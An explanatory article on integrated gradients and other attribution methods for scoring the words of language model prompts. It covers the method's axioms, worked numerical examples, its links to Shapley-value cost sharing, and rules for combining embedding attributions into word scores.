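# Integrated gradients and word importance scores for language model prompts

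## What it means to score the words of a prompt

A word importance score is a number for how much one word of a prompt, the text a person gives to a language model, contributed to the model's output. Engineers use these scores to find out why a prompt goes wrong, and researchers use them to find out which associations a model has learned. Integrated gradients is one of the best-known ways to compute them. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) proposed the method for neural networks in general and applied it to image, text and chemistry models.

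Users usually see the scores as a heatmap over the prompt. *Interactive Prompt Debugging with Sequence Salience* (Tenney, Mullins and colleagues, 2024) describes a Google tool that produces such heatmaps using two faster methods related to integrated gradients. In the paper's hypothetical example, a developer's model recommends restaurant dishes, and it has just suggested quiche Lorraine to a user who cannot eat eggs. The developer clicks on that recommendation, and the tool darkens the parts of the prompt with the highest scores. One dark line is in a worked example about onion soup. Because of a copying mistake, the next line recommends the soup to a diner who dislikes onions.

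The scores led the developer to the mistake, but Tenney and colleagues caution that most methods of this family give useful hints without causally predicting what a model will do. A heatmap can suggest more than this, namely that the model read the dark words closely and passed over the pale ones. Interpreting the scores requires knowing what they measure, which depends on how a model gets from text to an answer.

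### From text to a probability

A program called a tokenizer first cuts the prompt into tokens. Most common words are one token each, while rarer words are split into several. Even "spending" may become "sp" and "ending", an example from *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models* (Miglani, Yang and colleagues, 2023). The model then looks up each token in a table with one row for every token in its vocabulary. The row is the token's embedding, a list of numbers that represents the token at the model's input. Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, and each embedding has 16,384 numbers, according to the transformer chapter of the textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025).

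At this stage "bank" has the same embedding in a sentence about a river as in one about money. Context enters in the layers that follow. Each layer revises the list of numbers at every position, partly by mixing in material from earlier positions. After the last layer, the model converts the list at the final position into one raw score, or logit, for every token that could come next. A function called softmax turns the logits $u$ into probabilities that sum to 1:

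$$p_k = \frac{e^{u_k}}{\sum_j e^{u_j}}$$

A later draft of *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) works through this calculation for a toy vocabulary of four words. After "So long and thanks for", the logits are 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that". Their exponentials are about 3.32, 2.46, 1.11 and 0.61, which add up to 7.49. Dividing by that total gives probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. The model picks a token, adds it to the end of the text and repeats the calculation to get the next one.

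### Gradients and attributions

The network computes logits from embeddings using arithmetic on continuous numbers, so we can measure how much a logit changes when one number in an embedding changes slightly. That rate of change is the gradient. For example, if raising one number in the embedding of "thanks" by 0.01 raises the logit of "all" by 0.03, the gradient for that number is 3. One backward pass through the network computes these rates for every number in every embedding. The calculation has to start from embeddings because tokens are discrete and can't be changed slightly.

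The output under study is the target output. It may be the logit of one answer token, its log-probability or something else that the analyst can write as a single number. The simplest gradient score, in the notation of Ding and Koehn (2021), in *Evaluating Saliency Methods for Neural Language Models*, is

$$\psi(x) = \frac{\partial p_y}{\partial x}$$

where $x$ is an input feature and $p_y$ is the model's score for the prediction $y$.

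A gradient describes how the output responds to very small changes in the prompt's embeddings, whereas an attribution divides the output among the inputs that produced it. Sundararajan and colleagues define attribution for a network $F$, an input $x = (x_1, \ldots, x_n)$ and a second input $x'$, the baseline. The attribution is a list $(a_1, \ldots, a_n)$ in which $a_i$ is the contribution of $x_i$ to the prediction $F(x)$, relative to $x'$. They justify the baseline by arguing that people assign blame to a cause by comparing the outcome with what would have happened without it. The baseline might be a black image for a picture, or a set of all-zero embeddings for text. Integrated gradients computes attributions by adding up gradients along a path from the baseline to the real input. A word's score is a single number that combines the attributions for all the numbers in its embedding, or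 in several embeddings if the word has several tokens.

The scores also depend on the method. Ding and Koehn applied integrated gradients and two other gradient methods to one model's prediction of the word "are" after "U.S. companies wanting to expand in Europe". The three methods distributed importance differently over the seven words.

### Important for which output, compared with what?

A short prompt describes a man named Dave, a lawyer whose home is in Palm Coast, FL, and ends with "His personal interests include" for the model to complete. Miglani and colleagues, who work on Captum, an open-source library of attribution methods, scored five parts of the prompt against the continuation "playing golf, hiking, and cooking". They used Shapley value sampling, which swaps parts of the prompt for alternatives in random orders and averages the resulting changes in the output. A positive score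 means the word made the activity more likely.

| Part of the prompt | Golfing | Hiking | Cooking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dave | 0.466 | −0.264 | −0.452 |
| Palm Coast | 1.081 | −0.876 | −0.270 |
| FL | 0.607 | −0.362 | −0.351 |
| lawyer | 0.758 | −0.197 | 0.033 |
| His | 0.222 | −0.065 | −0.258 |

The occupation comes second for golf, fourth for hiking and last for cooking. The man's name has the strongest influence on cooking, and makes it less likely. Captum scores a chosen continuation by its log-probability, so 1.081 means that "Palm Coast" made golf about 2.9 times as likely, on average over the sampled comparisons. No column is the correct one, because the most important word in the prompt depends on which continuation is being scored.

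To interpret a score, readers also need to know what the word was compared with. In one of the code examples that Miglani and colleagues give for this prompt, the replacements are Sarah, Seattle, WA, doctor and Her. The score for "Palm Coast" then measures the effect of living in Palm Coast rather than in Seattle. Comparing Palm Coast with another Florida resort would be just as legitimate and would probably give a smaller score.

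The target can also be a comparison between two possible next words. For the prompt "Can you stop the dog from", the language model GPT-2 predicts "barking". Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, found that ordinary gradient scores usually put the most weight on the word just before the prediction, here "from". That word does matter, since it rules out verb forms without "-ing", but it does not explain why the model predicts "barking" rather than another "-ing" verb. They therefore replaced the logit of "barking" as the target with the logit of "barking" minus that of an alternative. The word "dog" favours "barking" over "crying", while "stop" favours "barking" over "walking", because people usually stop a dog from doing something unwelcome.

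Even after the answer token is chosen, its logit and its probability are different targets. Suppose a word in the prompt raises all four logits in the toy example by 1. The logit of "all" goes from 1.2 to 2.2, but its probability stays at 0.44 because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. In *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, Nguyen (2026) measured how much the choice of target changes the ranking of prompt tokens, using integrated gradients on the model OLMoE-1B-7B and 120 factual questions. The rankings by logit and by log-probability had a correlation of only 0.57, where 1 would mean the same order. The correlation between the rankings by log-probability and by probability was 0.47, even though those two quantities always put candidate answers in the same order.

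When a model writes a longer answer, its own earlier words become part of its input. Asked to translate "The dog is black", a model writes "Le chien est noir". The words "Le chien est" help to predict "noir", but the meaning of "noir" comes from "black", which is the word a person would be looking for. Across the 120 questions, the model's own tokens received 29 percent of the total attribution and the user's question 25 percent. The rest went to the standing instructions and to formatting tokens. Concluding from such scores that the prompt hardly mattered is what Nguyen calls the self-attribution fallacy. The remedy is to hold the generated words fixed so that only prompt tokens can receive a score. Doing so replaced nearly half of the five highest-ranked prompt tokens.

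### Four things that people call importance

People use "important" for at least four properties of a word in a prompt: its influence on the output, the attention weight on it, the information that the model stores about it, and its difficulty. A word's ranking often differs from one property to another.

Influence is what attribution methods aim at. In Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, a set of tokens influences a model if removing it would substantially affect what the model generates. The deletion test turns this definition into a check on word scores. One removes the $k$ words with the highest scores, runs the model on what is left of the prompt $X$, and records how far the log-probability of the original answer $Y$ falls:

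$$\text{drop} = \log p(Y \mid X) - \log p(Y \mid X \text{ without the top } k \text{ words})$$

If removing the highest-scoring words causes a larger drop than removing random words or another method's top words, that is evidence for the scores. But a prompt with many words missing may be unlike anything in the model's training data, which could also contribute to the drop.

Attention weight is a quantity inside the model. When a layer revises position $i$, each of its attention heads (small units that work in parallel) computes a weighted sum over that position and the earlier ones:

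$$\text{head}_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij} v_j$$

Here $v_j$ is a list of numbers derived from position $j$, and the weight $\alpha_{ij}$ sets how strongly position $i$ draws on it. In "The chicken didn't cross the road because it", a head might put high weights on "chicken" and "road" when updating "it", since "it" could refer to either. These weights are easy to read off and seem usable directly as importance scores.

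The formula shows why attention weights are not importance scores. A large weight on a $v_j$ close to zero adds almost nothing. After the first layer, position $j$ also holds information from the words before it. Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers with 128 heads each, so every pair of positions has 16,128 weights, and nothing in the model determines which of them to use as the score. Attention weights are also never negative and do not depend on the answer token under study. When the model chooses its next token, they are identical for "golf" and "hiking", so they could not reproduce the differences between the columns of the table above.

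Experiments support this, though less sweepingly than some early titles suggested. Jain and Wallace (2019) found in *Attention is not Explanation* that attention weights often failed to correlate with gradient measures of importance, and that very different weights could yield the same prediction. According to *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* (2022), a reply titled "Attention is not not Explanation" objected that the substitute weights performed less reliably than the learned ones. For text classifiers, Serrano and Smith (2019) concluded in *Is Attention Interpretable?* that attention is a noisy predictor of importance and not a fail-safe indicator. Naim and Asher (2024) argued in *On explaining with attention matrices* that one can isolate a part of the attention matrix that has a causal role in the output.

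Cohen-Wang and colleagues provide the most useful evidence because they compared attention weights with the effects of removing parts of the prompt in chat-style language models. In one example, they asked a model about a player's shortest field goal in a football report. One attention head gave high weights to the three distances that the answer mentioned, while two others gave high weights to apparently unrelated text. Averaging the weights over all heads predicted the effects of removal poorly for one of the models, Phi-3.5-mini. When they instead learned a coefficient for each head from removal experiments on 2,000 examples, the combined weights predicted the effects about as well as methods that run many removals for every new prompt. Attention weights therefore do contain information about influence, but the researchers needed removal experiments to identify which heads provide it.

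The model may hold a good deal of information about a word that has little effect on the answer, especially if other words supply the same content. *JoPA* (2024), which scores prompt words jointly, includes a case study of a prompt with the related tokens "publishing", "publish" and "book". Masking one of them leaves their shared content in place because the others still provide it, so each can look unimportant on its own. Researchers can measure information separately from both influence and attention. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) estimates how much each token's internal representation reveals about the model's output, and finds that attention weights largely follow that quantity, even after deliberate tampering with the weights. This gives some support for using attention as a rough guide, but a representation can reveal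 something about an output without having caused it.

Difficulty is how hard the word itself was to predict. The usual measure is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave the word before it appeared, which is also the quantity that training reduces. After "So long and thanks for", the word "all" scores about 0.8 and "that" about 2.5. The calculation uses only the word and the text before it, so no answer token affects it. Difficulty is therefore separate from influence. An unusual surname can be very hard to predict and make no difference to whether the model goes on to mention golf, while the word "not" may be easy to predict and still reverse the answer. People tend to spend longer on words they did not expect, so reading effort is related to difficulty, and a high influence score should not be treated as a sign of it.

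## Integrated gradients: the formula, its axioms and a worked example

Because a gradient covers only small changes around the actual input, an input may have done a great deal to produce the output and still have a gradient of zero. This happens when the output has stopped changing by that point. Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate this with a network that has a single input:

$$f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$$

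ReLU, a common component of neural networks, leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. As $x$ grows from 0 to 1, $f$ rises from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. If the baseline is 0 and the input is 2, the output rises by 1, and only $x$ could have caused the rise. But the gradient at $x = 2$ is zero, so a gradient score gives $x$ no credit. Multiplying the gradient by the input, another common score, also gives zero.

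Softmax can have much the same effect in a language model. The gradient of a token's probability $p$ with respect to its own logit is $p(1-p)$. When the answer has a probability of 0.999, this is about 0.001, so the gradient may be tiny for every word, even the one that determined the answer.

### Adding up gradients along a line

Integrated gradients gets around the problem by collecting gradients all the way from the baseline to the input. The score of input number $i$ is

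$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha (x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

As before, $F$ is the target output, $x$ the actual input and $x'$ the baseline. As $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1, the point $x' + \alpha(x - x')$ moves along the straight line from baseline to input. The integral is the average gradient for input $i$ along that line, and the factor in front is the change in input $i$ from its baseline value to its actual value. In the example above, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second half. The average gradient is therefore 1/2 and the input changes by 2, so $x$ gets a score of 1, which equals the total increase in $F$.

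Nobody can solve this integral by hand for a real network, so software replaces it with a sum over $m$ evenly spaced points:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) \approx (x_i - x'_i) \times \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial F\left(x' + \frac{k}{m}(x - x')\right)}{\partial x_i}$$

Each point takes one backward pass. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points were usually enough, though they used up to 1,000 for a translation model. When that model translated "good morning ladies and gentlemen" into German, the method attributed "und" mostly to "and" and "Morgen" mostly to "morning". In a prompt, each $x_i$ is one number in one token's embedding.

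### What the axioms require

Sundararajan and colleagues chose the formula on mathematical grounds because they did not trust the experimental tests available to them. If removing the highest-scored pixels barely changes a prediction, the scores may be bad, the model may be behaving oddly, or the damaged picture may be unlike anything in the training data. They could not think of an experiment that separated these explanations. They therefore listed properties that any reasonable attribution should have, which they call axioms, and looked for a method that has them:

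- *Sensitivity*: if the input and the baseline differ in one feature only, and the outputs differ, that feature gets a non-zero score.
- *Implementation invariance*: two networks that give the same output for every possible input get the same scores, whatever their internal design.
- *Linearity*: if $F = aF_1 + bF_2$, the scores for $F$ are $a$ times the scores for $F_1$ plus $b$ times the scores for $F_2$.
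- *Dummy*: if the output never depends on a feature, that feature scores zero.
- *Symmetry*: if swapping two features never changes the output, and the two have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline, they get equal scores.
- *Completeness*: the scores add up to $F(x) - F(x')$.

Plain gradients fail sensitivity, as the one-input network shows. Some methods that use a baseline pass that test and fail implementation invariance. One is DeepLIFT, which works backwards through the network but replaces each gradient with a ratio: the change in a unit's output between baseline and input, divided by the change in its input. Consider two networks:

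$$\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big) \qquad \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big)$$

The two networks compute the same function. Their output rises from 0 at the baseline (0, 0) to 1 at the input (3, 1). Integrated gradients gives $x_1$ a score of 1.5 and $x_2$ a score of −0.5 for both networks. DeepLIFT gives the same scores for the network on the left, but 2 and −1 for the one on the right. The chain rule makes gradients independent of how a network arranges its intermediate steps, but it does not hold for the ratios of finite changes that DeepLIFT uses.

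Linearity is useful for the contrastive targets of the previous section. If the target is the logit of "barking" minus the logit of "crying", each word's score is its score for "barking" minus its score for "crying". The dummy and symmetry axioms are less useful for prompts because their conditions are rarely met exactly. A language model's output usually depends at least slightly on every token, and swapping two tokens nearly always changes it.

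Completeness follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus, which says that adding up a function's rate of change over an interval gives its total change. Let $\phi(\alpha) = F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))$ be the output at a fraction $\alpha$ of the way along the line. By the chain rule, its rate of change is

$$\phi'(\alpha) = \sum_i (x_i - x'_i)\, \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}$$

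Integrating the right-hand side from 0 to 1 gives the sum of all the integrated gradients scores. Integrating the left-hand side gives $\phi(1) - \phi(0)$, which is $F(x) - F(x')$. Sensitivity then follows easily. A feature that has the same value in the input and the baseline scores zero, because $x_i - x'_i$ is zero. If only one feature differs, its score must equal the whole change in output.

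The proof needs a condition on $F$ that the 2017 paper stated too loosely. Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, point out that a continuous function called Cantor's staircase climbs from 0 to 1 even though its gradient is zero almost everywhere, so integrated gradients would score it zero. They prove completeness for functions whose output changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in input, provided that the gradient exists at almost every point of the line. Common networks satisfy the first condition, but the second can fail. For $\max(x_1, x_2)$ between (0, 0) and (1, 1), the two inputs are equal along the whole line, so the gradient does not exist there and the scores are undefined. Such a coincidence would be rare with thousands of embedding numbers.

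### The words "not good"

A very small model of sentiment shows what the scores mean and how they differ from the effect of removing a word. Let $g$ be 1 if the word "good" is present and 0 if it is absent, and let $n$ do the same for "not". The output is

$$F = g - 2ng$$

| Words present | $n$ | $g$ | $F$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "good" | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| "not" | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| "not good" | 1 | 1 | −1 |

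"Good" is positive alone, "not" has no effect alone, and the two together are negative. The baseline is the empty text, (0, 0), and the input is "not good", (1, 1). The gradients are

$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial g} = 1 - 2n \qquad \frac{\partial F}{\partial n} = -2g$$

On the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), both $n$ and $g$ equal $\alpha$. Both also travel a distance of 1, so the scores are

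$$\mathrm{IG}_{\text{good}} = \int_0^1 (1 - 2\alpha)\, d\alpha = 0 \qquad \mathrm{IG}_{\text{not}} = \int_0^1 -2\alpha\, d\alpha = -1$$

They add up to −1, the difference between the output for "not good" and the output for the empty text.

Two simpler scores give different results from integrated gradients. Gradient times input uses only the gradients at (1, 1), which are −1 for "good" and −2 for "not". The second score is based on removing each word. Removing "good" changes the output to 0, so its presence makes a difference of −1. Removing "not" changes the output to 1, so its presence makes a difference of −2.

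| Method | "good" | "not" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Gradient times input | −1 | −2 | −3 |
| Removing one word | −1 | −2 | −3 |

The last two rows agree only because this $F$ changes at a constant rate when one word varies and the other stays fixed. They would usually differ in a real network.

"Good" gets a score of zero even though deleting it changes the output. On the first half of the line, "not" is still weak, so strengthening "good" raises the output and contributes +0.25 to its score. On the second half, "not" is strong enough that strengthening "good" lowers the output, which contributes −0.25. The formula for $F$ also gives this result. "Good" adds +1 on its own, and the two words together add a further −2. Integrated gradients splits the −2 equally between them, so "good" gets 1 − 1 = 0 and "not" gets −1.

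This does not violate any axiom. The dummy axiom guarantees that a word with no influence scores zero, but not that a word scoring zero has no influence. Sensitivity does not apply, because the input and the baseline differ in two words. An engineer who deleted "good" because it scored zero would change the output from −1 to 0.

Completeness also provides a way to check the arithmetic. With ten points, the sum formula gives −0.1 for "good" and −1.1 for "not", which add up to −1.2 instead of −1. With fifty points, the total is −1.04. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend comparing the total with the true difference in output and adding points if the two differ. Passing the check means that the software has computed the integral accurately, but the engineer can't use it to predict what will happen when a word is deleted.

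### From telephone bills to neural networks

Economists had already studied the problem of dividing a joint result among those who produced it. The best-known solution is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley published in 1953. The players join a group one at a time in random order, and each receives the average change in the group's result at the moment of joining. For $d$ players, with $N$ the set of all of them and $v(S)$ the result that a subset $S$ achieves, player $i$ receives

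$$s_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d - |S| - 1)!}{d!}\, \big(v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big)$$

The fraction is the probability that exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$ in a random ordering, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) explains. "Not good" has two orderings. If "good" joins first, it adds 1 and "not" then adds −2. If "not" joins first, it adds 0 and "good" then adds −1. The averages are 0 for "good" and −1 for "not", the same as the integrated gradients scores.

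Ward, Kamkar and Budzik (2020), in *An exploration of the influence of path choice in game-theoretic attribution algorithms*, prove that the two methods agree whenever the output is a sum of single-feature terms and products of two features. The sentiment model has this form.

In Shapley's original theory, each player is either in a coalition or out of it. In 1974 Robert Aumann and Shapley extended the theory to a continuum of players, each too small to affect the result alone. Billera, Heath and Raanan (1978), in *Internal Telephone Billing Rates*, applied it to a telephone service that an organisation buys in bulk and charges to many small users. The rates had to be fair and cover all costs. Samet, Tauman and Zang (1984), who proposed the same kind of price for freight, say the organisation was Cornell University.

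The Aumann-Shapley price of a service is its average marginal cost, meaning the cost of one more unit, averaged as total demand grows from zero to its actual level with everyone's share held constant. A user's bill is that price multiplied by the amount used. If we replace cost with the model's output and demand with its input, the formula for the bill becomes the integrated gradients formula with a baseline of zero, and the requirement that bills cover all costs becomes completeness.

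Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, explain how the continuous version of the Shapley value follows from the original. They cut each feature into many small slices, treat every slice as a separate player, and compute ordinary Shapley values. When very many slices are added in random order, all features advance at nearly the same pace, so most orderings stay close to the straight line from baseline to input. If the output is smooth, the sum of each feature's slice values approaches its integrated gradients score. Sprumont (2005), in *On the Discrete Version of the Aumann-Shapley Cost-Sharing Method*, describes the corresponding billing rule, in which each unit a customer buys counts as a player.

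#### When the two methods disagree

Suppose the output is $\min(x_1, x_2)$, the baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 3). The output rises from 0 to 1. Along the straight line from the baseline to the input, $x_1$ is smaller than $x_2$, so only $x_1$ has a non-zero gradient. Integrated gradients therefore gives $x_1$ a score of 1 and $x_2$ a score of 0. The Shapley calculation changes the features from their baseline values to their input values one at a time, and the output rises to 1 only when the second feature is changed. Each feature is second in half of the orderings, so each gets 1/2.

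Slicing connects the two answers. With both features cut in half there are six possible orderings of the slices, and $x_1$ receives 2/3 on average. As the slices become thinner its share approaches 1. (For a similar case with inputs 5 and 1, Sundararajan and Najmi print Shapley values of 2.5 and −1.5. This is a slip: both should be 1/2, by the same reasoning.)

It is hard to say which answer is right. The smaller input limits the output, which favours integrated gradients. But the output would be zero if either input were zero, which favours equal shares. Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference "somewhat subjective". Their stronger argument against Shapley values was the amount of computation they need. An exact calculation for a prompt of 20 words requires running the model on about a million versions of the prompt, one for every subset of the words. Practical tools therefore sample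 orderings, as Captum did for the prompt about Dave.

The methods also evaluate the model at different inputs. Shapley values use inputs in which each feature takes either its actual or its baseline value, and Ward and colleagues argue that such inputs often lie far from the training data. They trained a decision-tree classifier on 600 points in two clusters along a diagonal, then added as many as 200 scattered points. Scores from a version of integrated gradients adapted to decision trees stayed fairly stable, while the Shapley values changed enough that one feature appeared up to six times as important as the other.

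This argument is weaker for words. A prompt with some words missing is still text, but the points between the baseline and the prompt are blends of embeddings that don't correspond to any text. Ward and colleagues accept that Shapley values are the right choice when a feature can only be wholly present or wholly absent, like a player on a sports team. Words are close to this case, because a partly present "not" has little meaning.

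### Is it the only method that satisfies the axioms?

The 2017 paper showed that integrated gradients satisfies its axioms and argued that they lead to this method in particular. The argument relied on a wider family called path methods, which add up gradients along any route from baseline to input, including curved ones. Sundararajan and colleagues made two claims that turned out to be false as stated. The first was that path methods are the only methods to satisfy implementation invariance, dummy, linearity and completeness, and the second was that integrated gradients is the only path method to satisfy symmetry.

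The claim about path methods came from a 2004 theorem by Eric Friedman on cost sharing. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, showed that the theorem does not carry over to neural networks. The theorem assumes that costs never fall when demand rises and that nobody's share is negative. These assumptions are natural for cost sharing, but a network's output can fall when a word is added, as it does from 1 to −1 when "not" is added to "good". The ban on negative shares also rules out paths that double back on themselves. Without it, methods that use such paths also satisfy all four axioms, and Friedman's theorem does not describe them.

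Lundstrom and colleagues repaired the result by adding another axiom, non-decreasing positivity. It requires that no input get a negative score if moving inputs from their baseline values towards their actual values never lowers the output. For smooth functions, the methods that satisfy this axiom as well as completeness, linearity and dummy are exactly those that use a route that never doubles back, or average over several such routes. Shapley values, the main rival to integrated gradients, are one of these averages, so both methods satisfy all four axioms.

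The symmetry claim failed for a different reason. The axiom applies only when two features have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline. Lerma and Lucas constructed a method that follows the straight line in those cases and a curve in others, so it satisfies the axiom but is not integrated gradients. They describe the construction as artificial and see no reason to give up the straight line.

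*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2025; preprint 2023) proved uniqueness properly, but with additional axioms. One result is that, among methods that use a single route without doubling back, only integrated gradients satisfies both symmetry and affine scale invariance, which requires scores to stay the same if a feature is converted from, say, Fahrenheit to Celsius. Another result covers attribution methods in general and adds proportionality, which requires the scores to be proportional to the inputs if the output depends only on the sum of the inputs and the baseline is zero.

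The proportionality axiom rules out Shapley values. For $(x_1 + x_2)^3$ at the input (5, 1), integrated gradients divides the output of 216 into 180 and 36, the same five-to-one ratio as the inputs, while the Shapley values are 170 and 46. If the inputs are dollars in a joint investment, a five-to-one split is clearly fair. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn acknowledge that the axiom looks less natural in machine learning. It is especially hard to justify for a prompt, because the numbers in its embeddings do not add up to any common quantity.

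A third result characterizes integrated gradients by how it divides products among inputs. For $x_1^{100} x_2$ with a baseline of zero, the Shapley value gives each input half, while integrated gradients gives $x_1$ a share of 100/101 because $x_1$ appears 100 times in the multiplication. Integrated gradients is the only method that always divides products this way and whose scores remain consistent when sums of products approximate a smooth function. This describes the method precisely, but it supports using the method only if you already accept how it divides products. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn think a single best attribution method is unlikely to exist. In cost sharing, it is already known that no method can have every desirable property.

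Even completeness has critics. Apollo Research's *Interpretability*, a post by an AI safety organisation that used integrated gradients to study connections inside networks, notes that people disagree about which axioms are common sense. One commenter replied that completeness was not worth wanting and that no sensible method could provide it. A defender answered that scores without some such limit would hardly count as attributions. In "Not good", the removal effects of −1 and −2 correctly predict what happens when someone deletes a word, but they add up to −3 and the output is only −1. To make the scores add up, a method has to divide the joint effect of the two words, so the scores no longer predict the effect of deletion.

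### What the axioms leave open

The axioms apply to whatever baseline the analyst chooses, so the same word in the same text can have different scores that each satisfy every axiom. In "not good", the score of "good" was 0 with the empty text as the baseline. If the analyst instead uses "not" as the baseline, only "good" differs between the baseline and the text, so completeness forces its score to be −1.

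In a language model, the baseline also determines the total that the scores must add up to. Suppose the all-zero embeddings gave each of 128,000 tokens the same probability. The log-probability of any answer would then be about −11.8. If the real prompt gives the answer a probability of 0.44, its log-probability is about −0.8, and the scores must add up to about 11. Much of that total may come from an effect that almost any prompt in ordinary English would have, which is to make common English words more likely than the rest of the vocabulary.

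The analyst can also choose which output to explain. Suppose that $F$ in the sentiment model is the logarithm of the odds that a review is positive. An analyst could instead explain the odds themselves, $e^F$, which rise and fall with $F$. The integrated gradients scores then become about 0.13 for "good" and −0.76 for "not". "Good" has gone from neutral to slightly positive, although neither the text nor the model has changed.

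Completeness gives the scores a unit. If the target is log-probability, a word with a score of 1.2 is assigned 1.2 units of the difference in log-probability between the prompt and the baseline. But words in a prompt rarely act alone, so the size of each word's share depends on how the method divides effects that several words produce together. The axioms don't cover the effect of deleting a word or the amount of processing the model spends on it, so whether the scores track either has to be tested by experiment.

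## From embedding numbers to one score per word

For one target output, integrated gradients gives a separate number for each embedding dimension of each token. With Llama 3.1 405B, a 20-token prompt would produce about 328,000 numbers. To turn these into a coloured prompt, software combines the numbers within each token, merges the pieces of split words, sets aside tokens that the user did not write, rescales the scores and assigns colours. The axioms do not determine how to do any of these steps, and different rules can give different words the highest scores.

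### Combining the dimensions

The simplest rule is to add up the numbers. If $a_{ij}$ is the attribution for dimension $j$ of token $i$, the token's score is

$$s_i = \sum_j a_{ij} \qquad \text{so that} \qquad \sum_i s_i = F(x) - F(x')$$

The scores keep their signs, and completeness still holds. Captum uses this rule, and according to a comment in its code, the inventors of integrated gradients did too. *Temporally-Resolved Token Attribution Reveals the Generation Dynamics of Diffusion Language Models* (2026) also uses it, adapting the method to models that fill in a text gradually rather than writing it from left to right. Some researchers average the dimensions instead, which gives the same ranking, but the scores no longer add up to the change in output.

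Others measure the size of a token's attributions with a norm. The L1 norm adds up their absolute values, and the L2 norm is the square root of the sum of their squares:

$$\|a_i\|_1 = \sum_j |a_{ij}| \qquad \|a_i\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_j a_{ij}^2}$$

Neither can be negative, so a word that pushed the model towards the answer looks the same as one that pushed it away. Both also lose completeness.

An invented example shows how much the rule can matter. A model has to decide whether the review "Bland soup, friendly waiter" is positive, and the target output is the logit of "positive" minus the logit of "negative". Each embedding has three dimensions, and the tokenizer splits "Bland" into "Bl" and "and". (The comma is left out.)

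| Token | Attributions | Sum | L1 norm | L2 norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bl | −0.6, −0.2, 0.1 | −0.7 | 0.9 | 0.64 |
| and | −0.4, −0.3, 0.0 | −0.7 | 0.7 | 0.50 |
| soup | 0.1, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.24 |
| friendly | 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.71 |
| waiter | 0.9, −0.8, 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.8 | 1.21 |

The sums add up to 0.4, which is the difference in the target between the review and the baseline. The L1 norms add up to 5.0, which corresponds to no change in the output. After merging the two pieces of "Bland", the ranking of the words depends on the rule:

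| Rule | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum, with sign | friendly (1.2) | soup (0.4) | waiter (0.2) | Bland (−1.4) |
| Size of the sum | Bland (1.4) | friendly (1.2) | soup (0.4) | waiter (0.2) |
| Size of the sum, averaged over pieces | friendly (1.2) | Bland (0.7) | soup (0.4) | waiter (0.2) |
| L1 norm | waiter (1.8) | Bland (1.6) | friendly (1.2) | soup (0.4) |
| L2 norm | waiter (1.21) | Bland (0.81) | friendly (0.71) | soup (0.24) |

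"Waiter" ranks first by either norm because it has two large attributions, 0.9 and −0.8, but these nearly cancel in the sum. The sum is more meaningful for someone editing a prompt, because they can include or leave out a whole word but can't include only the first dimension of its embedding.

The norms also depend on the coordinates in which the model stores its embeddings. For example, if a two-number embedding changes by (1, 1) from baseline to input, and the gradient is (1, −1) at every point between them, the attributions are 1 and −1. Their sum is 0 and their L1 norm is 2. If we rotate the coordinates by 45 degrees and adjust the model so that it computes the same outputs, the change becomes (√2, 0) and the gradient becomes (0, −√2), so both attributions are 0. The sum is still 0, but the L1 norm has fallen from 2 to 0.

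Norms have nevertheless done well in some experiments. Zaman and Belinkov (2022), in *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, used two multilingual models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. They scored English sentences and their translations, matched the words, and measured how well the scores agreed. For integrated gradients, the average correlation was 0.19 with the mean and 0.61 with the L2 norm. They treat agreement as evidence of faithfulness, reasoning that a model should handle equivalent sentences similarly. But scores that measure the effect of removing each word had a correlation of only 0.15, so high agreement doesn't imply that scores predict this effect. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2024), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, add that a model may behave differently in different languages, in which case faithful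 scores should differ too.

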